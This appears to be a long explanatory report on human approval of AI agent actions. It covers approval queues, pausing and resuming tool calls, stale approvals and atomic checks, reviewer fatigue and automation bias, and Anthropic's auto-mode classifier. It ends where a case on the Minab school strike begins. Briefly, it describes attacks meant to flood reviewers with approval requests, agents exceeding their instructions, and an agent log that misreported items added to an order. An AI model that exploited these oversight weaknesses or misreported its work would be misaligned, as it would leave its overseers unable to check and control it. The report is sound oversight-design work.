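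Suppose the buyer has time for 20 careful reviews a day, and 100 orders like the 40-day-old one arrive. Twenty reviews at a catch rate of 80% prevent about $5,800 in losses. If the buyer rushes through all 100 in the same time and the catch rate falls to 13.6%, the reviews prevent about $4,900. Rushing would be better only if the catch rate stayed above 16%. Real orders differ in value, so a company could prevent more losses by choosing the 20 orders where a review would save the most. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a similar approach that keeps the share of cases a classifier rejects below a fixed limit.

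Some of those 20 reviews should go to orders that look safe. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system learns whether its answer was right only when it sends the case to a reviewer. If the first few orders of some type happen to be fine, the system may stop sending that type for review and never correct an overly optimistic estimate of its accuracy. Their algorithm therefore assumes low accuracy for each type until it has enough reviewed cases.

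To save reviewers' time, AWS allows a person to approve a routine operation once and let later ones through, as long as the approval covers a specific command or resource. For example, a buyer might approve reorders of one kind of bolt from one supplier up to a set price. AWS warns against approving all future operations of a type, because that would remove human oversight from them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach reviewers. It also describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks designed to wear reviewers down with approval requests, so a sudden rise in escalations may need investigation.

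*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how many planted errors the reviewers catch. If the load goes over the limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If it lets the queue grow so that the agents can keep working, the buyer will either approve orders faster than anyone can check them or reach them after the prices have changed again.

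## Pausing an action and resuming it safely

Suppose the buyer can't review the bolt order until tomorrow. The system has to hold the order overnight and then resume where it stopped, even though the price or stock may have changed by then.

### How a platform holds an action

The platform holds the bolt order in the software that carries out the agent's tool calls:

1. Intercept the call. The agent calls the ordering tool to buy 50 boxes at $21 each. The tool requires approval, so the platform doesn't pass the call on.
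2. Save the state. The platform stores the call with all its details, along with whatever the agent needs to continue later.
3. Ask the reviewer. The buyer gets the proposed order and the evidence behind it.
4. Wait. The agent's program can shut down in the meantime.
5. Resume, amend or cancel the order, depending on the answer.

Saving the program's state is safer than leaving the program running while it waits. One AWS service ends a session after 15 minutes without a response to health checks, and a program that only waits for a reviewer can fail those checks. AWS advises storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences before notifying the reviewer. For the bolt order, this record would include the price list and the contract as the buyer saw them, so the system can later compare them with the current versions.

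If the buyer changes the order from 50 boxes to 20, the system should treat it as a new order with its own approval. LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, similarly advises creating a new job for a changed request rather than editing the old one when an outside system handles approvals.

Cancelling the order doesn't undo what the agent did before the pause, such as booking a delivery van. In Code Mode, a Cloudflare product for agents that write short programs to call their tools, undoing earlier actions is a separate operation. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains that it skips any action the developer hasn't written a way to reverse. An agent should therefore wait for approval before making such bookings if it can.

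### What three platforms store

LangGraph, Code Mode, and OpenAI's Agents SDK (a software kit for building agents) each handle a pause differently. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide covers the Agents SDK.

| Platform | What it stores | What happens after approval | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The agent's state at the pause | The interrupted step restarts from its beginning | The agent waits indefinitely |
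| OpenAI Agents SDK | The state of the run, including approvals and the application's own data | The run continues from the point of interruption | The guide gives no time limit, so the application has to set one |
| Cloudflare Code Mode | The program, the pending call, and a log of earlier calls and their results | The program runs again, with earlier results taken from the log | The run stays paused until a maintenance job marks it as rejected |

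How a platform resumes affects which facts the agent uses afterwards. Suppose a program looks up the price, finds $21, asks for approval and then places the order. While the buyer is deciding, the supplier raises the price to $24.

In Code Mode, the program gets $21 again because by default the log supplies the value from the first run. A developer can set the lookup to run again each time. But every run has to make the same calls with the same details, so changing the price in the order to $24 would end the run with an error. The error is inconvenient but safe, since the buyer never approved that price.

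In LangGraph, a lookup in the same step as the pause runs again when the program resumes and returns $24. The program could then order at $24 even though the approval was for $21. If the lookup was in an earlier step, the saved state still contains $21. LangChain advises reading prices, stock and policies again after a long pause. The program also has to compare the new price with the approved one to avoid ordering at a price nobody approved.

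OpenAI's SDK has an option to keep a tool approved for the rest of a run, and the saved state preserves that choice. If the buyer selects it for the first order, other orders in the same run can go out days later at prices nobody has reviewed. One approval can also cover several actions on a computer screen, such as moving the pointer and clicking, so the buyer needs to see all of them.

During a long pause, the company may also update the agent's code. OpenAI recommends saving a version number with the run and keeping the old version of the SDK installed so that the run can resume under it. For a purchase, it may be simpler to cancel the old run and have the updated agent propose the order again.

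### When nobody answers

AWS recommends a time limit, a second reviewer and a safe fallback, which is usually to block the action. Blocking works well for an ordinary purchase. If the company has plenty of bolts, it loses little by cancelling the order, and the agent can propose it again at the current price.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes sample code for expense claims that sets a time limit of seven days, sends a reminder after four hours and refers the claim to a manager after 24 hours. Seven days may be too long for a decision based on facts that can change. At the rate of 0.005 a day used earlier for bolt prices, about 3.4% of prices would change during the wait, and share prices would change far sooner. The time limit should be short enough that the request expires before the information behind it does.

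The sample code also shows how a timeout could accidentally act as an approval. One sample treats a timeout as an empty answer and stops. The basic sample never checks for an empty answer, so it would process the expense without approval if a timeout produced one. According to *Workflow steps and waits*, a guide to the same platform, the underlying wait instead raises an error when it times out, after 24 hours by default, which would stop both samples. A company should let a test request expire to see what its own code does.

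Some software, such as the agent platform OpenClaw, has a setting that can approve a plugin's request when it times out. This is a poor default for purchases, because orders that arrive when the buyer is busiest would go through without review.

Cancelling can also do harm. Suppose the company will run out of bolts tomorrow, which would stop a production line at a cost of $1,000. With the earlier figures, an unreviewed order would lose about $360 on average (18% of $2,000), so going ahead is cheaper than cancelling. Ordering a tenth of the quantity would be better still, because it keeps the line running and reduces the average loss to about $36 if the loss shrinks in proportion. The buyer should approve this fallback in advance, with a limit on price and quantity, so that the system doesn't have to treat silence as consent.

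Other work can often continue during the wait. OpenAI's SDK lets a run proceed with the calls a reviewer has approved while others remain on hold. The agent could reorder washers at a confirmed price while the bolt order is on hold, but it shouldn't tell a customer the bolts are coming. The company therefore has to record which tasks depend on the held order.

The buyer may also answer after the time limit. Code Mode resumes a run only if it is still paused, so a late approval can't revive a rejected run. Without a rule like this, a buyer who approves old requests on Monday could release an order that the company replaced on Friday.

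### The approved write that replaced a newer file

An approval that arrives in time can still be stale when the system uses it. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, a study from November, demonstrated this on DSH, a prototype agent system from DeepSeek, using live models and real file operations. Several sessions of a coding agent shared one file. Calling the starting version 7, the events were:

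1. Session 1 read version 7 and prepared a change, which went into the queue for approval.
2. Session 2 got approval for its own change and saved version 8.
3. The system released session 1's approved change while session 3 was reading the file.
4. Before writing, the system checked who had made the request, which file and type of operation it covered, and whether the permission was still current. Everything matched.
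5. The system didn't check the file's version, so session 1's change overwrote version 8.

Both approvals could have been sensible when the reviewers gave them. The error was applying a change to version 8 that was meant for version 7.

The researchers planned eight runs, covering two model families and four ways of handling the request, such as approving it once or cancelling it. Three runs failed during setup. In just one of the other five, the system executed an approved change to a file that had since been modified. This single case shows that the problem can happen in DSH, but not how often it happens there or in other systems.

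DSH did enforce withdrawn permissions. A company that tests only whether cancelling works could therefore wrongly conclude that its system handles old approvals safely.

The researchers then compared dispatchers, the programs that release approved actions, with and without a version check on 300 constructed cases.

| State of the file | Cases | Written without the check | Written with the check |
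|---|---|---|---|
| Changed since the approved version | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Unchanged | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Changed, then approved again at the new version | 100 | 100 | 100 |

This is useful evidence that a version check needn't block valid approvals. But the researchers constructed the conflicts and counted every newer version as a conflict, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the check works as designed. In live use, some of the 160 changes might have been harmless.

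### Tying an approval to what the buyer reviewed

A button that records only "approved" gives the system nothing to check later. For the bolt order, the record should include:

- the supplier, the part, the quantity and the price;
- the versions of the price list and contract that the buyer read;
- the time when the approval expires;
- an order number that the system can use only once.

A paused action can become unsafe to resume even if the version of the item being changed is still the same. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an application that approves payment of invoice 4711, after which someone puts the vendor on a blocklist. The invoice hasn't changed, so a version check would pass. Their system, EffectMatch, ties the approval to the state of the whole task, so blocklisting the vendor invalidates the approval.

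Comparing the facts at approval with the facts just before execution is often called a drift check. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes one for agents that change computer networks. For example, an agent gets approval to open a port (a network connection point) for a new service, but someone decommissions that part of the network before the agent acts. The broker, a program that holds the credentials the agent lacks, compares the live network with the evidence behind the approval and refuses to open the port. For a minor change, it can ask the agent to resubmit the request. If it can't find out whether anyone has withdrawn the approval, it blocks the action.

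A drift check that compares version numbers can be too strict, because even a harmless change to a record, like the audit entry in Zheng and colleagues' example, raises its version number. If every such change cancels an approval, the buyer will have to approve the same order repeatedly. The system should compare the facts that could change the buyer's decision, such as the price and the contract terms, and use the whole record's version number only when it can't separate those facts from the rest of the record.

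An expiry time can't replace the comparison. With a limit of ten minutes, the system would reject the order if the buyer spent half an hour on the phone with the supplier, even if nothing had changed. It would also accept an order whose price had changed two minutes after the request. An expiry time is still useful for facts the system can't check automatically, such as a price the supplier gave over the phone.

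Even an exact match between the approved and executed calls doesn't guarantee the approved result. In the invoice example, a database rule automatically adds a notification whenever someone marks an invoice as paid. Nobody approved the notification, but the database still reports success. EffectMatch makes the change in a private transaction, a group of database changes that can still be undone together. It lists everything that changed, compares the list with the approval, finds the extra notification, and reverses both changes.

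In the team's own tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct execution through and stopped every incorrect one. These results don't directly apply to a payment at an outside bank, because the company can't hold that payment open for inspection. If the payment's result is wrong or unclear, the system can only stop later tasks.

### Why the comparison and the write must be one step

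Suppose DSH had checked the version of the file just before writing. The overwrite could still have happened:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00.00 | The system reads the file and finds version 7, as approved |
| 10:00:00.02 | Another session saves version 8 |
| 10:00:00.05 | The system writes the approved change over version 8 |

A shorter interval makes this less likely, but another session can still write to the file between two separate steps. The comparison and the write therefore have to be atomic, meaning that no other session can change the file between them. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends rechecking the other conditions atomically too, immediately before the action. These conditions are the approval's authority and scope, and whether anyone has already used it.

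HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, can protect a record from an outdated change with an ETag, the same tag that lets a cache check its copy of a page. Suppose an agent reads a record with the tag "v7" and later sends its change with the condition `If-Match: "v7"`. If the record still has that tag, the server makes the change. If another program has since changed the record and its tag is now "v8", the server rejects the agent's change with the code 412, "Precondition Failed". The agent can then fetch the new version and ask for approval again.

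The condition works only if the server compares the tags and makes the change in one atomic step. If the server compares the tags first and writes the record afterwards, the same gap exists on the server. He and Yu's broker runs its drift check before it calls the network's control software, so a change could happen in between unless that software also enforces the condition.

The bolt price is harder to protect because it is in the supplier's system, which the company can't lock. The company can put the price in the order and make the order invalid at any higher price. The supplier's system then compares the prices when it accepts the order. If the supplier doesn't support such a condition, the company should still check the price just before ordering, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

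### Preventing a second execution after a resume

A resumed agent can also place a valid order twice. In LangGraph, this can happen because the interrupted step restarts from its beginning. If the step creates a draft order before asking the buyer, resuming it creates a second draft. LangChain advises putting such actions after the pause or in a separate step. Another solution is to make the actions idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect, for example by setting the quantity to 50 boxes instead of adding 50 boxes.

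Code Mode uses its log to avoid most repeated calls. It marks a call as executing before making it, and as applied after recording the result. If the machine fails between the two, the log doesn't show whether the call took effect. An approval can't resume a run in that state. A maintenance job later marks the run as an error, but someone still has to find out whether the order went through.

A lost reply from the supplier creates the same uncertainty. The company may receive 100 boxes if the system sends the order again, or none if it assumes that the first attempt worked.

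A second click on the approval button can also create a duplicate. To prevent this, He and Yu's broker reserves a single-use number before it acts, and any later attempt with that number fails. If the broker crashes when the action may already have happened, it treats the approval as used unless it can prove that nothing happened. The agent then has to request a new approval. This could delay a valid order, but if the supplier doesn't accept cancellations, requesting another approval is probably better than receiving 50 unwanted boxes worth $1,050. The buyer should still confirm with the supplier that the first order didn't go through before approving a replacement.

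The supplier can often prevent duplicates more reliably. If the company sends the same order number with every attempt, the supplier's system can recognise the number and return the first result instead of creating another order. The company has to save the number before the first attempt, because a new number after a crash would look like a new order. In Code Mode, a program that generates the number at random would produce a different one when it runs again, so Cloudflare provides a function that records the first number.

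If the supplier's system doesn't recognise repeated order numbers, the agent should look up the order there before trying again. If it can't tell whether the order exists, it should leave the order on hold and ask the buyer to call the supplier.

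## What people catch when they are asked to recheck

Putting the bolt order on hold helps only if the buyer notices what is wrong with it. In experiments, people often approve bad requests, but the rate depends on what information the request includes.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Until recently, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, an AI model called a classifier approves or blocks each proposed action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this classifier with human reviewers.

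A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

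| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both the testers and the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying attention to what they approve, would produce this pattern. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random, so the longer sessions may have differed in other ways. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start.

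In real use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are safe, so the low figure doesn't prove carelessness, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap suggests that they read plans more closely, probably because a plan shows what the agent is trying to do.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands through without asking. Almost all of those users have a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not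 its effect on the files. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was making the case for its new default, so someone else should repeat the experiment. The testers also worked in a test environment, and developers protecting their own projects might do better. Figures from real sessions partly address this concern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who keep manual approval may do different work from those who use auto mode.

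The bigger limit here is that the study used dangerous commands rather than stale facts. An attentive programmer can tell from a command's text that it deletes a database, but an order for bolts at $12 a box looks the same whether or not the price is current. So 13.6% isn't an estimate of how often buyers catch outdated prices, and the earlier cost calculation used it only as a pessimistic case. The real rate could be lower with a bare approve button and much higher with a good request.

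### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with the same problem for years, with software that interrupts doctors to warn them about drug interactions and other risks. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. At one large medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with narrower criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept it.

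*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm. It is less certain how strongly the number of alerts affects attention. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. However, the nurses rated their own vigilance, and busier wards may differ in other ways.

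*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override can reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision rather than a mistake. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* illustrates this with 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them. In 650 of those cases, the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, talk to the patient or review the chart.

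Choosing a reason from a list doesn't prove that the doctor followed through. But repeating a blood pressure measurement is a way to check whether the earlier reading is still current, and a hospital that counted only acceptances and overrides would have recorded it as an ignored warning. A purchasing system needs a similar option, such as "hold while I call the supplier". Without it, a buyer with doubts has to either approve the order or reject it.

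Narrower alerts seem to get more attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. The rate was 96% in emergency care but 43% in rheumatology, and 40% when the patient had taken this kind of drug before. Some of those doctors may have known that the patient tolerated the drug well, so a higher acceptance rate wouldn't necessarily have been better.

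### Automation bias in doctors and programmers

Reducing the number of requests won't remove automation bias, which can mislead a fresh, attentive reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

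The AI was simulated, and a hospital would probably not keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. But the first ten mammograms resemble the start of many automation projects. When an AI purchasing agent gets its first hundred prices right, the buyer learns to expect the next one to be right too.

Training doesn't prevent automation bias. In the 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. This group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. The group's average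 includes the three cases with sound advice. It also includes physicians who never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Reading a wrong recommendation therefore probably lowered a physician's score on that case by more than 14 points.

Hidden errors in code are closer to stale prices, because nothing on the screen signals a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

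Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so five more minutes might not have revealed the defects they missed. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also gave each participant tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. Immediately after such a failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. Eleven cases are too few to rely on, but the result suggests that telling a buyer about last week's outdated price won't keep them alert for long. Regular feedback may work better. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done,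 the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice could also explain the increase.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which doctors who had help from a chatbot wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the AI's text, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught an error in that text.

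People can also be too suspicious. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found "algorithm aversion", in which people tend to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgement. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. A general warning not to trust the purchasing agent might therefore lead an experienced buyer to block more good orders without finding more stale prices.

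### Checking an AI answer against its source

Most people don't open the links they are given to check the evidence. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users looked at references most often, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. People may also check in a way that can't reveal the error. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some of those who trusted the chatbot most asked it to confirm its own answer.

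The kind of evidence people see also affects what they catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer. The last column of the table is an approximate figure calculated from the two columns before it and the 30% error rate, and the paper does not report it.

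| Evidence | Time per answer | Judged correctly | Accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% |

The three groups were about equally confident, and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The explanation group did reasonably well overall because it accepted nearly all of the correct answers, but it also accepted more than half of the wrong ones. A company that compared only speed and overall accuracy could easily choose the AI explanation without realising that its reviewers were missing most errors.

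The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. An explanation that gave arguments for and against the answer might do less harm. The participants were also members of the public with little reason to care about the data. The type of evidence made no clear difference to accuracy on simple answers, but when an answer combined several parts of an article, participants were more accurate with the full text than with the explanation. The buyer may therefore need only the relevant line of the supplier's list to check a list price, but probably needs the full contract to check an answer about its terms.

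Better summaries can make people more confident without making their checks more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster than with the original interface, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the answers when they missed an error.

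In an earlier study by the same team, an agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. One participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Such a log comes from the system being checked, so it isn't an independent source. The buyer of the bolts should therefore see the supplier's list itself.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Some designs ask reviewers to give their own answer first, so that the machine's answer can't influence them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's diagnosis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The three-point difference between the two AI groups wasn't significant, but the trial was designed to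 detect a difference of about ten points and could have missed a smaller one.

Participants who saw the AI's advice first scored clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This isn't surprising, since the AI alone scored at least as well as either group and following it was usually right. The researchers hadn't planted errors in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence about whether making their own judgment first helps people catch a wrong answer.

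The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was probably anchoring on what the clinician had written. If a company asks its buyer to write down the expected price before seeing the agent's figure, it should withhold that estimate from the agent until the agent has finished its own lookup. Otherwise, agreement between the two figures could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

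There is better evidence for targeted warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases. The advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for the case at hand, averaged from three other language models and shown with a traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues together, the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

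This result seems to conflict with Irons and colleagues' finding that a second AI's opinion makes people miss errors. One likely reason is that they told their model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, whereas the traffic light rated the advice and could rate it poorly. It would give a stale price a poor rating only if the other models had newer information.

### A request that names the doubtful fact

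*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a request matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv", which contains the raw invoice data. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the user can find the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

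The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval request, and each volunteer judged 12 requests. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set.

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Sound requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
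| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant ones linked in a statement of the result | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the facts. The further gain from organising those facts, shown by the difference between the last two rows, could be due to chance. The better requests took about twice as long to judge as the short description, felt like more work, and led people to refuse a few more of the requests that were sound.

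Even with the short description, the volunteers caught 45% of the bad requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The scenarios were different, but the volunteers also knew their job was to approve or deny requests, and half of the requests they saw were bad. A buyer who sees one outdated price among fifty good ones will probably do worse than the table suggests.

A bare request for the bolts would read "Order 50 boxes of steel bolts for $600?" above an approve button. No amount of care would help the buyer find the outdated price in that. A better request would contain:

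- **The order:** 50 boxes of steel bolts at $12 a box, $600 in total.
- **The doubtful fact:** the $12 price, which a clerk recorded on 10 March, 40 days ago. Nobody has confirmed it since.
- **The newer evidence:** the supplier's own list, retrieved this morning, which shows $21 a box, or $1,050 in total.
- **The open question:** does the contract still guarantee $12?
- **The choices:** order at $12 under the contract, order at $21, hold while the buyer checks, or cancel.

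All three documents should open from the same screen, next to the supplier's phone number, so the buyer can check the price without relying on the agent. The request shouldn't recommend a price, because that could have the same effect as the explanations in Irons and colleagues' test. Hossain and colleagues' best version also described what the action would do and left the reviewer to decide whether the user had allowed it.

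Each request should also make sense on its own, because a buyer who returns from lunch to eight of them won't remember why the agent needed the bolts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what an approver has to keep in mind, including the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions, and argues that current interfaces aren't designed to support this.

The buyer also needs time and the authority to stop the order. Reading a contract takes minutes, so a buyer who is expected to answer in 20 seconds will guess. The evidence on authority is more limited, but in the blood pressure study, doctors' comments on overridden alerts often deferred responsibility to another physician. Some of those alerts had apparently reached someone who didn't think the decision was theirs to make. A junior buyer who needs a manager's permission to delay an order may likewise approve it despite having doubts.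 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an AWS feature that returns control to the person, who can change the details of an action or add missing information before it runs.

A request to recheck should reach the buyer while they can still act on it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced task time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. If the buyer corrects the bolt price before the agent works out a budget from it, nobody has to redo the budget. But a request can come too early. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that asked doctors to verify a patient's home medications before the pharmacist had finished the list. A purchasing system should finish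 its own cross-check before it interrupts the buyer.

### Automated reviewers and facts that only people can obtain

The strongest argument for automated reviewers is that they don't get tired. Anthropic's classifier performed as well after 50 prompts as at the start, and it can examine every action when a person has time for only a few. Having a person work with a capable AI also doesn't reliably improve the result. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

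However, the published design of Anthropic's classifier would make it poor at catching stale facts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the results of the agent's tool calls. This stops hostile text on a web page from influencing the classifier, but it also means the classifier can't check where a value came from. If it reviewed the bolt order, it would receive the $12 price but not the 40-day-old sheet behind it, much like a buyer with a bare approve button. An automated reviewer for prices would have to run the cross-check itself.

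In an early evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague instruction or an earlier approval as permission. A stale approval could cause the same error. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says the classifier is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The classifier did better than people clicking through prompts (89% against 13.6%), but that is a much lower standard than careful review.

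A person can also obtain facts that are in no database. A doctor can measure the blood pressure again. The buyer can call the supplier's sales manager and learn that the old price still holds until Friday, or walk to the workshop and find that the machine using these bolts is about to be scrapped. An automated reviewer can flag that such a fact is missing, but a person has to get it.

People are also needed to say what they want, which can change while the agent is working. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users often revised their idea of a correct result partway through a task. A buyer may want the lowest price on Monday but by Wednesday care only about getting the bolts before the production line stops, and the agent couldn't discover that change by checking the supplier's list.

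So it makes sense to let software compare every price and send the buyer only the few conflicts it can't resolve, each with a specific question. Experienced users of AI agents already seem to work somewhat like this. The Singapore Consensus reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. But interrupting works only while someone is watching, so an agent that places orders overnight still needs a hold that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

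## The Minab school strike: an outdated record that passed human review

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while it was in session. The US military still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Other counts of the dead range from 156 (Drop Site News, cited in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026) to 175 or more (Iranian authorities, cited by Human Rights Watch, 2026).

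The Pentagon opened a full inquiry in March but had not published its report by late November. Most of what the public knows about its findings comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously and said they could share only part of what they knew. They described small failures that added up, rather than one disastrous decision. Nobody outside the government can yet check their account against the report, and some of the officials may have reasons to shift the blame.

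### How the old record survived

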